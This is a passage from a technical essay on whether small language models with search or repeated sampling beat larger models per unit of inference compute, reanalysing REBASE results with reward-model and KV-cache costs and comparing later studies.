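On GSM8K, REBASE's advantage over sampling shrinks to between 0.7 and 1.9 points under weighted voting, and under best-of-n Mistral-7B scored 89.4 per cent with either method. The advantage also shrinks on the easier problems within MATH. Wu and colleagues split these problems by the benchmark's difficulty labels. For both Llemma models, REBASE and sampling did about equally well on levels 1 and 2, and REBASE was clearly better on levels 3 to 5. A plain vote already gets most of the easy problems right, so search has little left to correct.

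In earlier versions, Wu et al. also concluded that weaker models gain more from tree search, because the improvement was largest for Mistral-7B and smallest for Llemma-34B. But they ran the two 7B models with 32 solutions and the 34B model with only 8, which gave its search fewer branches to choose among. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of model strength from that of search width. In the ICLR version, they replaced this claim with the difficulty analysis.

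MCTS did worse than ordinary sampling at every budget on MATH500, and Wu and colleagues left it out of the GSM8K comparison because its trade-off between accuracy and compute was so poor. They partly blame the compute that rollouts take, but their version needed no rollouts, so its many unfinished solutions seem a better explanation. According to their appendix, the search was limited to 32, 64 or 128 expansions per question, with two new steps per expansion below the root. If a solution takes eight steps, 32 expansions are enough for only four complete paths that share nothing, and voting among a few closely related solutions helps little. The results are evidence against MCTS as they configured it, and a version that had to finish more of its branches might do better.

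All of these results concern mathematics. In an earlier draft, Wu and colleagues listed this as a limitation and speculated that REBASE would work in other domains, since it needs only a function that scores partial solutions. The ICLR version adds checks with a Llama-3 model and on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, but its conclusions about model size are based on Pythia and Llemma models.

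### Adding the cost of the scorer

Every FLOP count so far leaves out the reward model, which is why majority voting and weighted voting have the same FLOP counts in Wu and colleagues' table.

The March 2025 text does not correct for this. In the instructions for Wu et al.'s code, the reward model runs on its own server, and for ordinary sampling a separate script scores the solutions afterwards. The instructions do not mention FLOPs.

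It is still common to count only the generator's compute. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) use a 7-billion-parameter model to check each step written by a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but when they compare compute with accuracy, they measure compute in generated tokens. At $2N$ FLOPs per token for a model with $N$ parameters, checking a step once takes nearly five times as much compute as writing it. Wang and colleagues did include the scorer's compute when they tested DORA, and for REBASE it was about seven times the generator's.

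For Wu and colleagues' models the correction is simple. Reading a token costs a model about as many FLOPs as writing one, so scoring a 280-token solution with the 34B reward model takes

$$2 \times 34\times10^{9} \times 280 \approx 1.9\times10^{13}$$

or 19 trillion FLOPs, against 3.9 trillion to write it with Llemma-7B. A scored solution then costs 23 trillion from the small model and 38 trillion from the large one. The small model's advantage per solution falls from about 4.9 times to 1.7 times.

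This assumes that the scorer reads each token once. If it had to reread the whole partial solution after every step, scoring an eight-step solution would take about 4.5 times as much compute. A smaller scorer, with 7 billion parameters, would bring the advantage back up to 2.9 times, though its scores would probably be worse and the accuracies would change too.

Adding the scorer at the same rate changes the MATH500 comparison considerably:

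| Configuration | Generation only (trillion FLOPs) | With scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, weighted voting, 32 solutions | 125 | 734 | 43.5% |
| 34B, weighted voting, 8 solutions | 152 | 305 | 41.0% |
| 7B, REBASE, 32 solutions | 148 | 867 | 46.8% |
| 34B, REBASE, 8 solutions | 177 | 354 | 42.9% |
| 34B, REBASE, 32 solutions | 708 | 1,416 | 49.2% |

In the pairs that looked evenly matched, the small model's runs now use about 2.4 times as much compute as the large model's. With 867 trillion FLOPs, Llemma-34B could produce and score about 20 REBASE solutions. Interpolating between its results at 8 and 32 solutions (on a log scale) gives an accuracy of about 47 per cent, level with the small model. For weighted voting, the same method gives about 43.4 per cent, against the small model's 43.5. Two-point interpolation is crude, but on these estimates the small model no longer leads.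 It is behind at higher budgets, where Llemma-7B reaches 45.5 per cent with 256 scored samples, using about 5,900 trillion FLOPs, while Llemma-34B reaches 46.7 per cent with 64, using 2,400 trillion.

The comparisons under plain majority voting are unaffected, since they use no scorer. But they are also the least favourable to the small model, which leads by 1.1 points on MATH500 and trails by 4.3 on GSM8K.

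REBASE's advantage over sampling many more solutions holds up well. When both methods use the same generator and scorer, the correction multiplies the compute for both by the same factor, so the ratio stays at about seven for Llemma-7B. Sampling still falls short if it drops the scorer. The 867 trillion FLOPs that REBASE needs would generate about 220 unscored Llemma-7B solutions, but a weighted vote over 256 reached only 45.5 per cent, and plain voting, which needs no scorer, did worse than weighted voting on ordinary samples.

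The narrower claim in the body of the paper, that Llemma-7B with REBASE beats Llemma-34B with majority voting at every budget, partly holds up. With 867 trillion FLOPs, Llemma-34B could write about 46 unscored solutions, and a plain majority vote over those would probably fall short of the 46.7 per cent it got from a weighted vote over 64. The small model therefore likely keeps its lead at that budget. At low budgets it is unclear which model does better, because a REBASE solution from the 7B model takes about 27 trillion FLOPs once scoring is included, while an unscored solution from the 34B model takes about 19 trillion.

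The 34B scorer also makes the small model less practical. In the abstract of the first version, Wu and colleagues recommended small models with sophisticated search for "end-devices", but a device running their version of REBASE would have to run the scorer as well. The ICLR abstract does not include this recommendation.

Whether the Pythia result holds depends on which version of a caption is correct. In the first version of the paper and on their project page, Wu and colleagues describe the Pythia experiment as plain majority voting. In the ICLR version they describe it as weighted voting, but give the same fitted equation. If it was majority voting, the equation counts all the compute used. If it was weighted voting with the 34B reward model, scoring a solution from the 410-million-parameter model took about 83 times as much compute as generating it. With scoring included, the 12-billion-parameter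 model would use only 1.3 times as much compute per token as the smallest one, instead of 29 times, and there would be little reason to choose the smallest at any budget.

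## Later experiments with other models and other measures of cost

### Many attempts against one from a larger model

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared a small model given many attempts at each MATH500 problem with a larger model given one. The small model was a version of Google's PaLM 2. The larger one had about 14 times as many parameters and answered by greedy decoding.

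The small model could use its extra compute either to revise its own answer several times in a row or to search with a process reward model. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts, then chose the best settings for each level. Wu and colleagues had applied one strategy to every problem. Choosing the strategy by difficulty matched the accuracy of best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, not counting the compute spent on the 2,048 attempts.

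Their budget also covers training. Suppose the large model has $M$ times as many parameters and both models train on the same data. The small model then uses the same total compute as the large one if its inference compute goes up by a factor of

$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

where $R$ is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it was trained on. When $R$ is small, the saving on training is spread over few questions, so each question gets a lot of extra compute. With $M=14$, the three values that Snell and colleagues tested give:

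| $R$ | Extra inference compute for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The small model generally did better when $R$ was low or the questions were easy for it. On the hardest questions, extra attempts helped very little, and the larger model was the better use of compute. The last row is closest to Wu et al.'s setting, because the factor would be exactly 14 if training compute were not counted. In that row, the small model still did better on easy questions but did worse on harder ones. The claim for small models is therefore limited to problems that they already solve some of the time.

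The comparison may also slightly favor the small model, because Snell and colleagues gave the large model more parameters but no more training data. Under the Chinchilla rule, they would have split the extra training compute between parameters and data.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, compared models much further apart in size. They paired policy models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families with reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion, and reported the best result among best-of-n and two kinds of beam search. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72.2 per cent on MATH500 with 512 solutions per problem, while Llama-3.1-405B scored 71.4 per cent with one.

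That lead is only four problems out of 500, and it disappears on harder problems. On AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 competition for strong high-school students, the 1B model solved 3 and the 405B model solved 7. The 3B Llama model is a better example, since it beat the 405B model on both tests, scoring 75.6 per cent on MATH500 and solving 9 problems on AIME24.

Liu and colleagues report $3.07\times10^{17}$ inference FLOPs for the 3B model and $4.25\times10^{17}$ for the 405B model, so on their count the larger model used more compute. They give no such figures for the 1B model. The 3B figure is about what the model needs to write 256 solutions of 400 tokens to each of 500 problems, so it seems to leave out the reward model. If so, even the smallest reward model they tested would bring the total to about $4.6\times10^{17}$, slightly more than the 405B model used, and a 7B reward model would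 bring it to about $1.0\times10^{18}$. The 3B model's win is still impressive, but it probably took more inference compute than the 405B model's single answer to each problem.

The 405B model also never got to vote or search. Liu and colleagues did give larger Qwen2.5 models that chance, on MATH500:

| Policy model | One solution | Majority voting | Best strategy with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
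| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

With a good reward model, the 7B model came within a point of the 72B model. This is better evidence for Wu et al.'s claim than the headline result, because both models could use extra attempts. But the 7B model used a 72B reward model to reach 91.0 per cent. With a 7B reward model it scored 88.0 per cent, still slightly above the 72B model's majority vote. MATH500 is also too easy to separate these models well, because hard problems, where size might matter more, make up a small part of it.

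### When the scorer is wrong

Wu and colleagues used only one reward model, so they could not tell how much their results depended on it. Liu and colleagues found that the choice of reward model matters a lot. When Llama-3.1-8B searched with reward models from the Skywork or Qwen2.5-Math series, its accuracy rose substantially as the compute budget grew. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow reward models, search did worse than plain majority voting.

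Their explanation is that a reward model gives unreliable scores to solutions unlike those in its training data. Unreliable scores harm search more than best-of-n, because search uses them at every step and can discard a good solution early. This may help explain why REBASE improved Mistral-7B more than Llemma-7B in Wu et al.'s experiments. The Math-Shepherd data came from a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on MetaMath, which is very close to the Mistral model that Wu et al. used.

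The choice of reward model can also change how much compute a search uses. With the same policy model and nominal budget, searches with one RLHFlow reward model generated nearly twice as many tokens as searches with another, probably because the first was trained on longer solutions. Comparing searches by number of solutions can therefore be misleading even when the policy model is the same.

Liu and colleagues found that small models in the Qwen2.5 family did better with search than with best-of-n, while large ones did better with best-of-n. At 72 billion parameters, best-of-n was the best method at every difficulty level. Wu and colleagues had dropped their early claim that weaker models gain more from tree search, which rested on an uneven comparison. These results suggest the claim was right, at least for beam search.

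For code, a program can run tests instead of asking a reward model, but the tests may miss errors. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a system that keeps sampling until a solution passes. More attempts make it likelier that something passes, but they do not make a passing solution likelier to be correct. So a weak model can never catch up if

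$$P_{\text{strong}}(\text{correct}) > P_{\text{weak}}(\text{correct}\mid\text{passes the tests})$$

Suppose 30 per cent of a weak model's attempts are correct and another 10 per cent are wrong but pass the tests. Then only three quarters of its passing solutions are correct, however many times it tries. A strong model that is right 80 per cent of the time on its first attempt will beat it.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this on two benchmarks of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then used the far more thorough tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check which of those were correct. They drew at least 200 samples per task and model on HumanEval+, and 50 on MBPP+. Weaker models had a larger share of false positives, meaning wrong solutions that pass the original tests. Several of them could not have matched a single attempt from OpenAI's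 GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even with free computation. With a penalty of 4, it was 5 or fewer for all four of the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. This is because most easy tasks get a passing solution within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong. With a penalty of 4, accepting a solution is worthwhile only if it has at least an 80 per cent chance of being correct.

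These small optima depend on the penalty for a mistake. If there is no penalty for false positives, continuing to sample does no harm. The optimum was also much higher for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama-3.1-70B, especially when the penalty was low. The limit does not apply to proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs. Nor does it apply directly to Wu et al.'s voting, which has its own limit. But a small model's high coverage on code should not count as accuracy unless the tests are very good.

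### The cost of reading memory

All the comparisons so far count arithmetic. A chip must also fetch numbers from memory before it can compute with them, and with long texts the fetching can take longer than the arithmetic. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, add this to the cost. For $n$ solutions of $L$ tokens each, from a model with $N$ parameters and a prompt of $L_p$ tokens, their formula is

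$$\underbrace{2nNL}_{\text{parameters}} + \underbrace{r\,n\,D_{\text{KV}}\,(2L_pL+L^2)}_{\text{attention arithmetic}} + \underbrace{I\,D_{\text{KV}}\,(2L_pL+nL^2)}_{\text{reading the KV cache}}$$

The first term is the $2N$ FLOPs per token, and the second is the computation for attention. $D_{\text{KV}}$ is the number of values the KV cache stores per token, and $r$ is the number of attention heads that share each stored value. Because the second term grows with $L^2$, doubling the length of a solution quadruples the attention computation.

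The third term covers fetching those stored numbers. The factor $I$, the amount of arithmetic the chip could do in the time it takes to read one byte, converts memory reads into equivalent FLOPs. The prompt part has no factor $n$ because all the solutions share one copy of the prompt. The formula leaves out reading the model's parameters because a busy server reads them once for a large batch of requests.

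Small models do badly by this measure because their caches are large for their size. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 gigabytes, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 gigabytes. Qwen3-32B has over 50 times as many parameters, but its cache for the same text takes up only 8 gigabytes. If only parameters are counted, a 4B model can write about 28,000 tokens with the resources a 14B model uses to write 8,000. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that the 4B model can write only 9,000 when the $L^2$ terms dominate.

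On AIME24, this reversed the advice for Qwen3 models. Extra resources were better used on a larger model up to about 14 billion parameters, and beyond that on longer reasoning or more samples. The 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models even at accuracies below 40 per cent, and following the new rule cut the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. For the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which are smaller models trained on R1's output, the threshold was 7 billion. The 7B model has an unusually small cache, less than a third the size of the 14B model's. Sadhukhan and colleagues measured repeated sampling by coverage, so these results don't show how well a vote or a reward model would choose among the answers.

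Wu et al.'s solutions were only about 280 tokens long, while Sadhukhan and colleagues were concerned with thousands. For any one model, the cost of reading back a solution's own tokens, relative to parameter arithmetic, is about 15 times lower at 280 tokens than at 4,096. Even so, it is not negligible for Llemma-7B, which stores 262,144 numbers per token. Llemma-34B stores only 98,304, because groups of its heads share entries. Nvidia's B200, the chip Sadhukhan and colleagues took as their reference, can do roughly 280 operations per byte read. Ignoring the small prompt and attention-arithmetic terms, one solution then costs, in trillions of FLOPs or their equivalent:

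| Model | Parameter arithmetic | Reading the cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | 3.9 | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Llemma-34B | 19.0 | 2.2 | 21.2 |

The small model's advantage per solution falls from 4.9 times to about 2.2. Counting the 34B reward model, which Wu and colleagues left out, lowers it to about 1.4. This is a rough estimate for a busy server, and most of the change comes from Llemma-7B's design. Mistral-7B, which shares stored entries between heads, would need only about 1.4 trillion for its cache. So the reversal does not fully apply to short solutions, but memory can still remove much of a small model's advantage.

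Sparse attention changes the result again. Each new token reads only a limited number of stored entries, so computation grows in proportion to length instead of its square. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models then became Pareto-optimal over a much wider range of budgets. Some of these results assume an ideal choice of which entries to read, but a practical version still matched ordinary attention with 8.58 times fewer resources.

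Sadhukhan and colleagues accept that small models may be better suited to personal computers that handle one request at a time, because reading the parameters can dominate the cost there. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study of reasoning models on MATH500, measured waiting time directly. Splitting a 14B model across four chips made it only 1.7 times faster on average, and splitting a 1.5B model made it slower than running it on one chip. Independent samples avoid this problem because each chip can generate its own.

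### Training a model that will be sampled many times

Wu and colleagues took their models as given. Roberts and colleagues, who chose the model size $N$, training tokens $D$ and number of samples $k$ together, set two limits:

$$6ND \le C_{\text{train}}, \qquad 2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}$$

One of their two methods adds a term for repeated sampling to the Chinchilla formula for loss:

$$\hat L(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

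The other method predicts pass@k directly. Here $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, and they fitted the other constants to 106 checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) with 5 million to 901 million parameters. A smaller $N$ raises the second term but leaves room for more training tokens and more samples, which lower the third and fourth terms. In both methods, the optimal number of training tokens per parameter is far above the 20 or so that the Chinchilla rule implies.

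Roberts and colleagues trained 21 such models to check. With equal training and inference budgets, the best of them beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9 per cent and one with 455 million scored 27.3 per cent. The two constraints imply that the smaller model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and could make 27 attempts, compared with two for the larger model.

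This extends the case for small models to training, but under favourable conditions. Success is measured by coverage, meaning that one correct answer among the 27 attempts is enough, and no vote or reward model has to find it. The inference budget is also set per token, which ignores differences in answer length. All the models have under a billion parameters, and on some tasks both the small and the large model almost always failed. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the winning score was 0.14 per cent against 0.07. The small model's advantage survived fine-tuning, though it sometimes shrank. After one form of fine-tuning, the small model led by 66.8 per cent to 57.6 on the science questions in SciQ.

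### Models trained to reason at length

One long chain of reasoning can beat a search over many short solutions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B with search and a 72B reward model scored 91.0 per cent on MATH500 and solved 11 of the 30 AIME24 problems. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size, using a single chain of reasoning and no reward model, scored 92.4 per cent and solved 19.

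With a reward-guided strategy, the distilled 7B model solved 25 AIME24 problems, about one more than the full DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that it beats R1 on both AIME24 and MATH500, but in their results R1 scored higher on MATH500, with 97.3 per cent to the small model's 95.2. They also report that the small model used about five times fewer inference FLOPs. Their figure for R1 appears to count all of its 671 billion parameters, although R1 uses only about 37 billion for each token. If only those are counted, the small model used almost four times as many FLOPs as R1.

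In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined long reasoning with REBASE. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. To lengthen its reasoning, they kept it from stopping and added the word "Wait". This raised its AIME24 score from 50 to 57 per cent before the gains levelled off. They then ran REBASE with Wu et al.'s reward model and 16 parallel solutions, and accuracy rose faster with the number of tokens than under majority voting.

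Somewhat surprisingly, a reward model built for short solutions from 2023 models still helped here, even though mismatched reward models did badly in Liu and colleagues' tests. REBASE also beat longer reasoning, but only a weak form of it, in which the prompt asked for a certain number of steps. At the longest setting, 12 of the 30 answers exceeded the model's context window. The token counts leave out the reward model. The experiment also used only one model size, so it tests REBASE but not whether small models have an advantage.

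*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that larger models need fewer tokens to reach an answer, which could have given them an advantage in long reasoning. The study tested five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four artificial tasks: adding a list of numbers, checking brackets, deciding whether a string has an even number of ones, and finding an item in a list. Correct answers from the larger models were not consistently shorter. A token from the 70B model takes about 47 times as much parameter arithmetic as one from the 1.5B model, so each attempt takes about that much more computation.

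Larger models could handle longer problems, however. The chance of success fell roughly exponentially with problem length, and the length scale of this decline grew more slowly than model size. For addition, the length scale was 26 numbers for the 1.5B model and 364 for the 70B model, increasing by a factor of about 1.6 with each doubling of the parameters.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when many cheap attempts are worth more than one expensive one. Suppose success starts near certainty for very short lists and falls towards zero, attempts are independent and equally long, and a free checker recognises a correct sum. The expected arithmetic per correct answer is then proportional to model size divided by the chance of success:

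| Numbers to add | Success, 1.5B | Success, 70B | Cheaper per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 97% | 1.5B, by 33 times |
| 100 | 2.3% | 76% | 1.5B, by 1.4 times |
| 200 | 0.05% | 58% | 70B, by 24 times |

The two models break even at about 110 numbers. Without a perfect checker, they would break even at fewer, because at 100 numbers only about 2 in 100 of the small model's answers are correct, and they have to be picked out from the wrong ones.
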